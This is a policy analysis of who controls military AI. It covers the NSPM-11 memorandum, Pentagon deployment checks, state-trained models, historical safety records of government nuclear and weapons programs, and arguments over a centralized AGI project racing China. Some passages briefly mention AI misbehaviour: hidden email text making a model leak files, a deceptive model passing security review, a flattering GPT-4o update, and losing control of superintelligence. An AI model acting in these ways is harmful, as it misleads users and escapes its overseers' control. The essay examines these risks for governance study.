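In June, NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, extended the Pentagon's position to every national security agency. Section 2(c) requires agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Nguyen reads the sentence's approval condition as covering everything in the list, so a company could disable a system if the government agreed. But grammatically, the condition may apply only to modifications. A company would then have to give up any ability to shut the system down, which is practically impossible if the company also hosts the model.

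Either reading conflicts with the arrangement OpenAI described in February, when it said it had full discretion over its filters and would keep updating them. If a new filter blocked requests that a unit made every day, OpenAI would have degraded a fielded system. OpenAI's July statement repeats the earlier restrictions and does not address this conflict. The government could resolve it by approving certain filter updates in advance or by running its own copy of the model. If it ran its own copy, OpenAI could no longer see independently how the military uses the model.

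Suppose a company discovers that hidden text in an email can make its model send files to an outsider. It would install a fix for civilian customers the same day, but for a military customer it would have to tell the government and wait for approval. The wait might last an hour, or much longer if commanders preferred a known flaw to an interruption during an operation. If troops had depended on GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI could not have rolled back the update that made the model flatter users on its own authority.

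Control over changes also has a safety benefit. A test result applies only to the version tested, and an update can alter behavior in ways the vendor did not intend, so a military has good reason to refuse a new version until it has tested it. But section 2(c) treats an urgent safety fix the same way as an unwanted new restriction.

Section 3(b) requires officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They can terminate for default, which means the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations or testing, but the agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

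The word "repeatedly" gives companies some room to refuse, since a single refusal probably doesn't count. The policies in section 2 also forbid censorship and unlawful surveillance, so a company that helped an agency with either could in theory lose its contracts, though an agency is unlikely to punish a vendor for doing what the agency asked.

Trump also ordered agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly. Hegseth's January strategy requires systems with interchangeable parts, so that one company's model can replace another's. These measures sensibly reduce dependence on a single supplier, and they also make any one supplier's refusal matter less.

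### What still restrains the military

The military has its own checks on deployment, and some are stricter than any company's. Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review every new weapon before the military buys it. They assess whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at a particular military target. But a general-purpose model that summarizes intelligence is not a weapon, so it can affect who is killed without going through this review.

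Nearly every military computer system needs an approval called an authority to operate. The program's staff describe the system and the data it will handle, and choose security controls. Assessors test the controls and list the remaining weaknesses. A named senior official then either refuses approval or signs a statement accepting the risk, usually for a fixed period, and can withdraw approval later. This is the closest military equivalent to the sign-off before a commercial launch. But the review concentrates on cybersecurity, such as whether intruders could get in or data could leak out, so a model that deceives its users could pass. Hegseth has also told officials to accept one another's approvals quickly, so one official's approval may be enough for much of the department to use a model.

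The software instruction that took effect in September adds a more relevant check. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon organizations must assess the risks of each AI-enabled capability for its particular use, confirm before deployment that it meets performance benchmarks, and keep monitoring it in operation. The Pentagon issued the instruction eight months after Hegseth's attack on blockers, so the push for speed has not eliminated all caution.

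Once the military has fielded a system, commanders are responsible and can face discipline or a court-martial for breaking the law of war. Punishment for mistakes tends to be mild. In October 2015, an American gunship crew mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members administratively but prosecuted none, because investigators found that they had not known they were striking a hospital. A commander who relied on an approved model's recommendation would have a similar defense, and perhaps a better one. OpenAI warns that people reviewing an AI system's output may defer to it or lack the time to assess it.

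Military lawyers advise commanders on targets and can catch errors before an attack, but they have no veto. In February 2025, Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. Their successors may give equally frank advice, but they know that their predecessors were fired.

Most of these checks come from Pentagon policy, not statute, so the Barrier Removal Board can waive many of them, at least on paper. The law of war applies whatever the board does, but the procedures that help commanders obey it are easier to remove.

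### Is "lawful" enough?

Supporters of any-lawful-use clauses appeal to democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and elect a Congress that changes the law, but they have no say over an AI company's terms of service, which can change when the company changes owners or wants a new customer. Michael made the practical version of this argument when he asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" On this view, a company that won't support weapons work shouldn't be a supplier to the department.

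OpenAI accepts much of this. In its principles, it rejects decisions by "a small group of private actors" and calls for democratic institutions to decide how governments use AI. The military's own rules of engagement also regularly forbid attacks that would be legal, because killing civilians can lose a war. Commanders may well permit less than the "any lawful use" that the vendor must allow.

The opposing argument is that "lawful" is too weak a test when lawmakers have not dealt with what AI makes possible. Surveillance is the clearest example. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers. In the past, agencies had too few analysts to study millions of people's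 purchased records. A model can combine those records into a profile of each person with little human labor, and no statute clearly forbids it. OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on purchased data, which suggests both saw that existing law left a gap.

Amodei defended Anthropic's other limit, on fully autonomous weapons, mainly on the grounds that today's safeguards are inadequate, and a manufacturer usually knows better than its customer what its product can't reliably do. An air force wouldn't treat an engine maker's warning that its engine will fail above a certain altitude as a private veto over military policy. The surveillance limit, by contrast, is a political judgment on which a company has no special authority. The vendor therefore has a stronger claim to be heard on weapons than on surveillance, even though the public has more need for someone outside the executive branch to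 set limits on surveillance.

Congress should decide how the military may use AI. Nguyen argues that lawmakers should write the surveillance prohibition into statute, because the dispute left open whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Until Congress acts, leaving the decision to "elected government" mostly means letting the executive branch interpret its own powers. Horowitz, writing alongside Nguyen, reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound even by rules Congress sets.

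Limits set by companies are a poor substitute for such a law. Within about three months of Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon had eight other companies under contract for its classified networks. The refusal left the Pentagon without a leading model and made the argument public, but it did not stop the military from getting AI for the disputed uses from other companies.

### When the state trains the model

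If a state laboratory trained the model, no vendor could refuse anything. The government would control all five parts of the deployment decision, though the effects would be mixed.

A government model might never have a release date, so the 30-day rule would have no date to count from. Staff could start using an early version as soon as it became helpful, and a test model could gradually become an operational one without anyone deciding to deploy it. Section 2(b) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to share the AI they build across the national security agencies "where possible", and section 4(f) orders exchanges through which those agencies can pass models to one another. A model that one agency built to study foreign missiles could therefore reach a unit that plans cyberattacks, and the memorandum does not require a new review of the model's dangers before the transfer.

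If the government owned the model, its power to withdraw it would be stronger in some ways. Commanders could shut the model down without breaching a contract or negotiating with a supplier, and government engineers could repair it without asking permission. The government could also see how people used the model, whereas a vendor may see very little of how its model is used on a classified network. But the officials responsible for ordering a shutdown would have come to depend on the model, and no company could overrule them if they kept it running.

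Refusals would change most. A military laboratory would probably train its model to refuse to give unauthorized users nerve-agent recipes, because the military has its own reasons to prevent that. An unlawful order from an authorized commander is a harder case. Human soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, so an operation that needs thousands of them gives many people a chance to object. Replacing them with a model that obeys every authenticated command would remove that protection. Section 2(c) requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law, so a laboratory would have grounds for training its model to refuse illegal orders. Commanders would resist, because a model that misjudged the law could refuse a lawful order in combat.

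The public would also lose its main source of information about deployment decisions. People know what the Pentagon wanted from Claude because Anthropic refused, published its reasons and sued. An engineer in a state laboratory who objected to the same uses would have no contract terms to enforce and probably no right to sue over how the military used the model.

Other forms of government program would keep some outside restraint. Companies in a state-directed consortium might own part of the model and would still employ the researchers, who could threaten to leave. Contractors that run the national laboratories would be less able to resist, because section 2(c) applies to any "commercial entity" and the government would direct them anyway.

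If a US government laboratory trains a frontier model by the end of 2030, there is about a 90 percent chance that nobody outside the department that built it and the White House will have the power to block its first operational use. There is perhaps a 60 percent chance that the department will adopt written limits on the model stricter than "any lawful use", as it already does for its troops through rules of engagement. Even if those limits are sensible, the department could drop them without telling the public.

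## How did earlier government programs handle dangerous technology?

When a government and private companies have run the same hazardous technology, the government has usually worked under looser safety rules and has often had the worse safety record. The US Navy's reactors are the main exception, though much of that program is also secret. Cases where both handled the same hazard are the most useful, because differences between their records are then less likely to come from the technology itself.

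### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The best statistics come from facilities that aren't secret. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well public and private owners obey the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Each law sets the same standards for both, and a public hospital's boiler pollutes much as a private hospital's does.

The clean-air sample covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The drinking-water sample covers 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 89 percent of them. Regressions compared facilities while holding other measured differences constant, including size, past violations, local poverty, state and year.

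| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority violator" of clean-air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
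| A fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps are smaller than the percentages suggest. Public power plants and hospitals were only about one percentage point more likely to be in violation than private ones. The widest gap, in testing and reporting, is probably the most informative, because those failures depend more on a utility's managers than on the river it draws from.

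Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by arguing that public agencies have a harder time complying than companies do and are harder to punish. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. When a public agency is fined, the public that the regulator is supposed to protect pays, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't put the Navy out of business. Agencies also have allies in the legislature. After the Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court over the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, Congress gave it an exemption.

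The study is weak evidence about federal programs because most of the public facilities belonged to towns and counties. Only 15 power plants, 49 hospitals and 73 water utilities were federal. The gap in clean-air violations between public and private facilities was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis included every type of large polluter. Public hospitals and utilities often serve people whom private firms avoid, and the study's controls only partly account for this. Konisky himself cautioned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

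A later study of water pollution found partly opposite results. In the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities but reported more diligently, and regulators punished them more often. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones. *Effectiveness of public versus private ownership* suggests that one reason a public owner might do better is that unsafe water can bring protests that hurt officials politically.

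Earnhart and Jacobson also found that government facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator acted against them, while private facilities showed no significant change. Public ownership alone therefore predicts little about compliance. But every facility in these studies had an outside regulator and published data, and a classified program might have neither.

### Reactors with and without a license

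Nuclear energy is a closer comparison, because for 20 years one American agency oversaw both its own weapons reactors and the power reactors of private utilities. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009) traces how the safety rules for the two kinds of reactors diverged. The Library of Congress prepared this history for the board itself, and it favors the board, but the rules began to diverge long before the board existed.

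Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. The commission had to produce weapons and also set and enforce the safety rules for producing them, an arrangement called self-regulation. It had good scientific advisers but was free to ignore them. In 1948 one panel warned that continuing the current waste disposal practices for decades would present "the gravest of problems". The weapons sites kept filling tanks and burial grounds with waste for decades.

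A 1954 law let companies own nuclear reactors with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the government's own reactors didn't need one. At first this made little difference, since officials judged both case by case and the same expert committee advised on both. But the committee accepted the government's early plutonium reactors without containment, a sealed structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident, and later called for containment at commercial plants.

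Licensing slowly changed how the commission oversaw commercial reactors. Officials who might have to refuse a license needed standards they could defend, so in 1962 the commission made its reactor siting criteria binding regulations. It hired more safety staff and separated them from the staff who ran its programs. Members of the public could demand hearings and go to court, and by the early 1970s opponents of nuclear power were using the hearings to delay plants and make them more expensive.

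For its weapons work, the commission wrote its standards into internal orders, which it could change without public notice, and then into contracts. Contractors tended to treat the standards as goals to reach over time. In theory the commission could cancel a contract over safety, but it needed the contractors to make the bombs.

Even the commercial rules did not satisfy the commission's critics. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes complaints in the 1960s that standards for radiation and reactor safety were weak. Many people also saw a conflict of interest because the commission promoted the industry it regulated. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates President Ford's signing of the law that broke up the commission to 11 October 1974. The new NRC took over regulating commercial reactors and had no duty to promote them.

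Congress left the same conflict in place for weapons by making a separate agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department, responsible for both producing nuclear weapons and keeping that production safe. The same reform, which was meant to make regulators independent, moved the expert committee on reactor safety to the NRC. The committee then turned almost entirely to commercial plants, so the weapons reactors lost outside reviewers.

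The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 tested both systems. About half the core of a commercial reactor in Pennsylvania melted four years after the NRC opened, so having an independent regulator did not guarantee safety. But the NRC and the industry responded quickly. The NRC stationed inspectors at every licensed site and put much more weight on operator training. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares what it learns, usually without naming the plant.

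The Energy Department reviewed its own reactors in 1981 and found that it had no coordinated program for applying the lessons of the Three Mile Island accident and lagged behind the commercial nuclear industry in setting requirements for operators. The arms buildup of the early 1980s then raised demand for warheads, and weapons plants put off maintenance and upgrades to meet it.

The accident at the commercial Three Mile Island plant released about 15 curies of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer. The government's Hanford weapons site in Washington State released roughly 700,000 curies, most of it between 1944 and 1947. Much of that difference comes from wartime haste and the type of work, since Hanford dissolved spent fuel to extract plutonium and power plants do not. But in December 1949, in peacetime, Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies in one night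 to test methods for detecting Soviet plutonium production. A large federal study later found no clear link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, so Hanford's releases may have done less harm than these figures suggest. Even so, the people downwind had no say in the 1949 experiment, were not warned to keep their children off fresh milk, and did not learn of the release until 1986.

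Strict commercial regulation also had drawbacks. No American utility ordered a reactor for decades after 1978. High costs and weak demand for electricity were much of the reason, but hearings and changing rules added to the costs. Some of the coal plants that ran instead killed people through ordinary air pollution, and a comparison of nuclear accidents doesn't include those deaths.

### An adviser for the weapons sites

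A lawsuit brought outside control to the nuclear weapons sites. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury, and the Energy Department argued that atomic-energy law exempted the plant from hazardous-waste rules. A federal judge rejected that argument in 1984. The Chernobyl disaster two years later, along with revelations about aging American plants, persuaded Congress that the department should no longer oversee its own nuclear safety alone.

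Congress considered a strong regulator and decided against it. Some policymakers feared that delay in the name of safety would amount to "unilateral disarmament". In September 1988, Congress compromised by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which had many features that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had recommended. The board's five experts can investigate, issue subpoenas and hold public hearings. They can't fine anyone or close a plant, but the energy secretary has to answer their formal recommendations.

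The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) reported that it had made 174 recommendations in its first nine years and that the secretary had rejected none. Offenhauer found that this was still true of its formal recommendations after two decades. An adviser can get such a record by recommending only what it expects to be accepted, and accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. But because the secretary had to answer publicly, the board clearly had influence that the commission's old panels had lacked.

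The board argued in its 1998 report against giving the weapons sites a real regulator. It warned that licensing and lawsuits could delay work on the nuclear arsenal, and said it knew of no savings that would offset the cost. An advisory committee to the energy secretary had recommended such a regulator in 1995, and the NRC had offered to take the role. A government working group estimated that full NRC regulation would cost $150 million to $200 million a year, or $50 million to $60 million if the NRC and the board shared the work. The board had an interest in the outcome, because full NRC regulation would have abolished it.

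The 1998 report also quoted a 1987 National Academy of Sciences finding that contractors had run the production reactors without a major reactor accident and had lost at most a tenth as many workdays to injuries as US industry as a whole. That is good evidence about the safety of reactor workers, but it doesn't cover the waste tanks, the mercury, or plants without reactors, such as Rocky Flats in Colorado, where plutonium caught fire in 1957 and 1969.

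Congress kept the compromise, so the board remained an adviser and relied on the Energy Department's cooperation more than a licensing authority would. This weakness showed in 2018, when the department issued an order restricting what its staff and contractors could share with the board. Congress had to strengthen the board's legal right to information the following year.

Commercial nuclear oversight may now be moving toward the government model. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) describes the Trump administration's push for swift approval of new reactors, including pilot demonstrations. An order Trump signed in May 2025 lets the Energy Department authorize some privately built test reactors without a Nuclear Regulatory Commission license.

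### The Navy's reactors

The Navy has run reactors since 1955, for more than 7,000 reactor-years, and reports no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The reactors had classified designs and operated inside warships during an arms race. The program regulates itself, and Congress kept it outside the safety board's authority. Its record shows that self-regulation and secrecy do not always lead to poor safety.

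Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval reactor program until 1982, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. He could make a request as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official. He used this power mostly to slow down people who wanted to cut corners, though the arrangement seems open to abuse. His office controlled each reactor from design to disposal, including the contractors who built it and the training of its crew. He interviewed officer candidates himself. Offenhauer credits the program with rigorous testing, strict adherence to written standards, and procedures that the system's designers helped write.

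Rickover also kept the engineering conservative. Apart from one early submarine, whose sodium-cooled reactor the Navy soon replaced, the fleet used pressurized-water reactors, so engineers and crews built up experience with a single type. Inspectors examined crews at sea and could recommend that a ship stop operating its reactor. Civilian experts with clearances, from the same committee that advised on commercial plants, reviewed new designs. They could not veto a design, but the designers had to defend their work to people outside Rickover's command.

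The Navy also had unusually strong reasons to care about safety. Sailors sleep a few dozen meters from the reactor, and a serious accident could have closed ports around the world to the fleet and turned Congress against the program. When Rickover retired, the government preserved his arrangement by executive order and later in law. The director still answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department and normally serves for eight years, much longer than most military officers hold a post.

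Most of this record comes from the Navy's own reports, and the Navy's definition of a reactor accident is narrow. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a leak had probably led to an automatic reactor shutdown, which left the boat without the power to surface. In 2007 a Navy inspection found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's water and falsified the logs, and the Navy removed the captain. But an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would have been very hard to hide for 70 years, so the main claim is believable.

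Other military reactor programs had much worse safety records. In January 1961 a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three servicemen when one of them lifted the central control rod too far. Crews had already reported that the rods were sticking. The Army program worked under the same commission as Rickover's but had nobody with his authority. The Soviet navy was as secretive as the American one and more rushed. Eight men on the submarine K-19 died within weeks of a coolant leak in 1961, and ten people died when another submarine's reactor exploded during refueling in 1985.

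After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the nuclear industry borrowed some of Rickover's methods, such as disciplined record-keeping and more detailed operating rules. Few government programs managed to copy his whole system, which needed a leader who had technical expertise, stayed in the job for decades, and could delay a warship.

### Los Alamos

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this impossible. The reaction would die out if the hot air lost energy as radiation faster than fusing nitrogen nuclei released it, at every temperature the air could reach.

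Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up the calculation. They concluded that even under pessimistic assumptions, energy losses always exceeded gains, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the worst point. They added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". The report is dated August 1946, 13 months after the first bomb test, and stayed classified until the 1970s. The physicists had settled the question to their own satisfaction before the test, but no outside body had reviewed their work.

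The scientists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the program deserves credit for checking. But the same laboratory made a serious mistake in 1954, when its scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshalls, and officials took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Nobody outside the secret program could have known in advance that its experts were right about the atmosphere but wrong about the lithium.

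Los Alamos was also careless with a danger it understood. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core while working at night. The brick reflected neutrons back into the core and briefly started a chain reaction, and he died 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules, but the following May Louis Slotin used a screwdriver to hold two half-shells apart while showing colleagues how to bring the same core close to a chain reaction. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after this second accident. A third worker, Cecil Kelley, died in 1958 after a chain reaction in a tank of plutonium waste.

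Daghlian and Slotin were risking their own lives, which usually gives people good reason to be careful. Slotin was also among the world's best experts on this kind of experiment. He had done it many times without harm, and nobody with authority over him made him stop.

### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and its successor injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. They wanted to know how fast the body gets rid of it so that they could set exposure limits to protect workers. With one possible exception, the patients were not told they were in an experiment that could not help them.

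In April 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. A congressional report described the injections in 1986 but attracted little notice, and most of the patients' names became public only when the journalist Eileen Welsome tracked them down in 1993. President Clinton then appointed an advisory committee, which found evidence of nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most were probably harmless studies with small amounts of radioactive tracer. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people who had received injections.

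The government did have rules about consent. The commission's general manager set conditions for human research in 1947, but few researchers seem to have heard of them. In February 1953 the defense secretary adopted the Nuremberg Code, which requires a subject's voluntary consent, for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. His memorandum was Top Secret, so doctors without a clearance could not read it and patients could not appeal to it.

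Openness did not prevent every abuse. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis go without treatment for 40 years. Its doctors published their results in medical journals, but almost nobody objected until a former employee went to the press in 1972. Publication helps only if some readers are willing to act and someone speaks for the victims.

### Sverdlovsk

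On 2 April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet bioweapons program who later moved to the United States, said colleagues had told him that a worker removed a clogged filter and left a note, but that the supervisor did not record the removal in the log. The next shift, he said, started the machinery without a filter. Investigators have never been able to confirm his account.

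The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not admit what the laboratory was for. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Local doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients, and a pathologist identified anthrax only about eight days after the release. People can fall ill weeks after breathing in spores, and early antibiotics prevent many deaths, so a prompt warning would probably have saved lives. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists kept tissue samples.

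The cover story fooled capable people abroad, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who found the meat explanation plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in 1988. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line.

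### What separates good records from bad

All these programs had skilled scientists, and nearly all had written safety rules or expert advice. They differed much more in who could stop the work and who would suffer if it went wrong.

| Program | Internal experts who could stop work | Outside check | Time pressure | Main people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy reactors | Yes | Civilian design reviews, without a veto | High, but safety staff could impose delays | Crews |
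| Commercial reactors after 1979 | Yes, and an industry evaluator | Licensing and resident inspectors | Commercial | Workers and neighbors |
| Weapons sites before 1984 | Rarely, against production goals | Almost none | High | Workers and neighbors |
| Los Alamos hand experiments | On paper | None | High in 1945, lower in 1946 | The experimenters |
| Plutonium injections | No | None | High at first | Patients |
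| Sverdlovsk | Apparently not | None | Probably high | Workers and neighbors |

The power to stop work seems to matter most. The weapons sites had experts who foresaw the waste problem in 1948, but the commission's advisers could not delay a warhead. Rickover's staff could delay a ship, though they were not obviously cleverer than those experts.

Outside inspectors become more important over time, because a strong internal authority can weaken when its leader retires or production becomes urgent. Outsiders may then be the only people with both the standing and the motive to object. Nearly every improvement at the weapons sites began with a court, Congress or public alarm. Outsiders can also use powers an agency would rarely use against itself. FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats in 1989. In 1992 Rockwell, the former contractor there, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5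 million, while the Energy Department, which had supervised it, paid no criminal fine.

Time pressure did harm mainly where nobody could resist it. The U.S. Navy was also in a hurry, and took the first nuclear submarine from keel-laying to sea in under three years. Secrecy made other problems worse because it kept out experts who might have noticed errors and victims who would have complained. But the American and Soviet navies were both secretive, so secrecy can't explain the difference between them.

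Programs were most careless with people who had no say in them, such as hospital patients, Marshall Islanders and families downwind of Hanford. Sharing the danger makes a program safer only if the people exposed have some authority. Soviet submariners, for example, lived as close to their reactors as American submariners did, but they could not make the shipyards slow down.

These judgments rest on a handful of cases, and the four factors tend to occur together, so no statistical test could separate their effects. The Navy's record may be due as much to a well-understood type of reactor as to good management.

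### The cases nobody counted

Historians know about secret programs mainly through scandals, lawsuits and declassified files, none of which gives a fair sample. Governments have reason to hide their failures, so some are missing from the record. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated thousands of square kilometers. The Soviet government denied it until 1989. The CIA had reports of the disaster by the early 1960s but did not publicize them, perhaps because Americans might have asked about their own plants.

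Official counts can also be much too low. The Pentagon's public list has 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained government documents that recorded at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968 alone, involving about 1,250 weapons. Many of these were minor, and the two lists use different definitions, but an estimate of the rate of near misses based on the public list would have been far too low.

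Successes in secret programs can also go unnoticed. In 1960 and 1961, Los Alamos secretly ran a series of small experiments to check whether an accidental blow could set off a nuclear explosion in a stored weapon. The scientists confirmed a problem with some designs, and the government fixed it. The laboratory published an account in 1987, but few people have heard of it because prevented accidents attract little attention. Programs that officials canceled as too dangerous may have left even fewer records.

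Companies also hide failures. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power admitted it had falsified safety records at its reactors for years. The drinking-water statistics depend on what states report to the EPA. A 2011 GAO audit found that states underreport violations, and Konisky and Teodoro think any bias probably favors public utilities.

The missing cases probably make secret programs look better than they were. Officials can declassify successes whenever it suits them, as the Navy does with its safety figures, but failures usually become public only after a lawsuit, a defection or a change of government. Most of what outsiders know about accidents in secret American programs concerns the 1940s to the 1980s, when workplace and environmental rules were weaker everywhere. The record of today's programs could be much better or worse.

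## Could a government program be overseen better than a company?

A government program could in theory be safer than any AI company, because it could stop work without losing customers or letting a domestic rival catch up. Several researchers have proposed ways to use this advantage. Critics worry that the program would race China instead, and that nobody could restrain the people in charge of it.

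### The case for one project

Most of these proposals concern a single national project, either a state-directed consortium or a state laboratory, that absorbs the leading American developers. Both forms seem unlikely by 2030, but many of the arguments also apply to smaller government programs.

The ability to pause is probably the best reason to centralize. A company that stops training gives its competitors time to catch up, and in 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, partly because of this pressure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a single project could set one set of thresholds for stopping, and no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring them.

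A larger lead over China would also make pausing easier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains that pooling American computing power might speed up the project. The project could then use its lead to pause when pausing matters most, as AI goes from human level to far beyond it.

Harris and Harris argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that investors underfund both security and research on controlling very capable systems. A government could pay for this work, protect model weights with its own counterintelligence services, and give testers classified information about threats.

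Elected officials would also be in charge, rather than a corporate board that may be weak. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

Several of these benefits don't require a government takeover. The Energy Department already shares what it knows about nuclear risks with Anthropic. The government could provide or require strong security at several companies. Congress could require every developer to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model, an option Forethought suggests. Centralizing would also eliminate domestic competition and give elected officials direct control, which regulation can't fully do, but both changes have serious drawbacks.

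### Racing China instead

A national project would end the race between American companies but might intensify the one with China. Forethought notes that China could respond by centralizing its own AI development, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. The American project might become slow and bureaucratic, and would lose some of the new ideas that competition produces. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

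Officials might also refuse to pause once they had a lead. If a president had persuaded Congress to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on beating China, a pause would look like surrender. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a separate intelligence office to track China's progress, so that the people building the model can't exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

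Competition between companies can also help safety. Rivals have reason to examine one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may also pay for a safer product if they can recognize one. A single project would lose these incentives, although teams inside it could still compete.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but ask what would follow if both were true.

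One consequence is a greater risk of war. A system that could defeat every other military would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centers before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

Better security doesn't solve this problem. The United States gains little lead if foreign spies can steal the project's work, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. First, America's rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. Second, the project might stay hidden, but specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its energy use would reveal it. Third, China might expect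 to win, but that would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The same assumptions make the AI harder to control. It would have to improve extremely fast to surpass every military and every competing AI system before anyone could respond. Researchers would have very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

Even so, a government that cared only about survival might race to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build their own.

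What would change this decision is confidence that China will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but would rather race than be the only one holding back. The numbers below are theirs. Their own table prints each pair in the reverse of the usual order, but the argument needs the payoffs to be these:

| | China holds back | China races |
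|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

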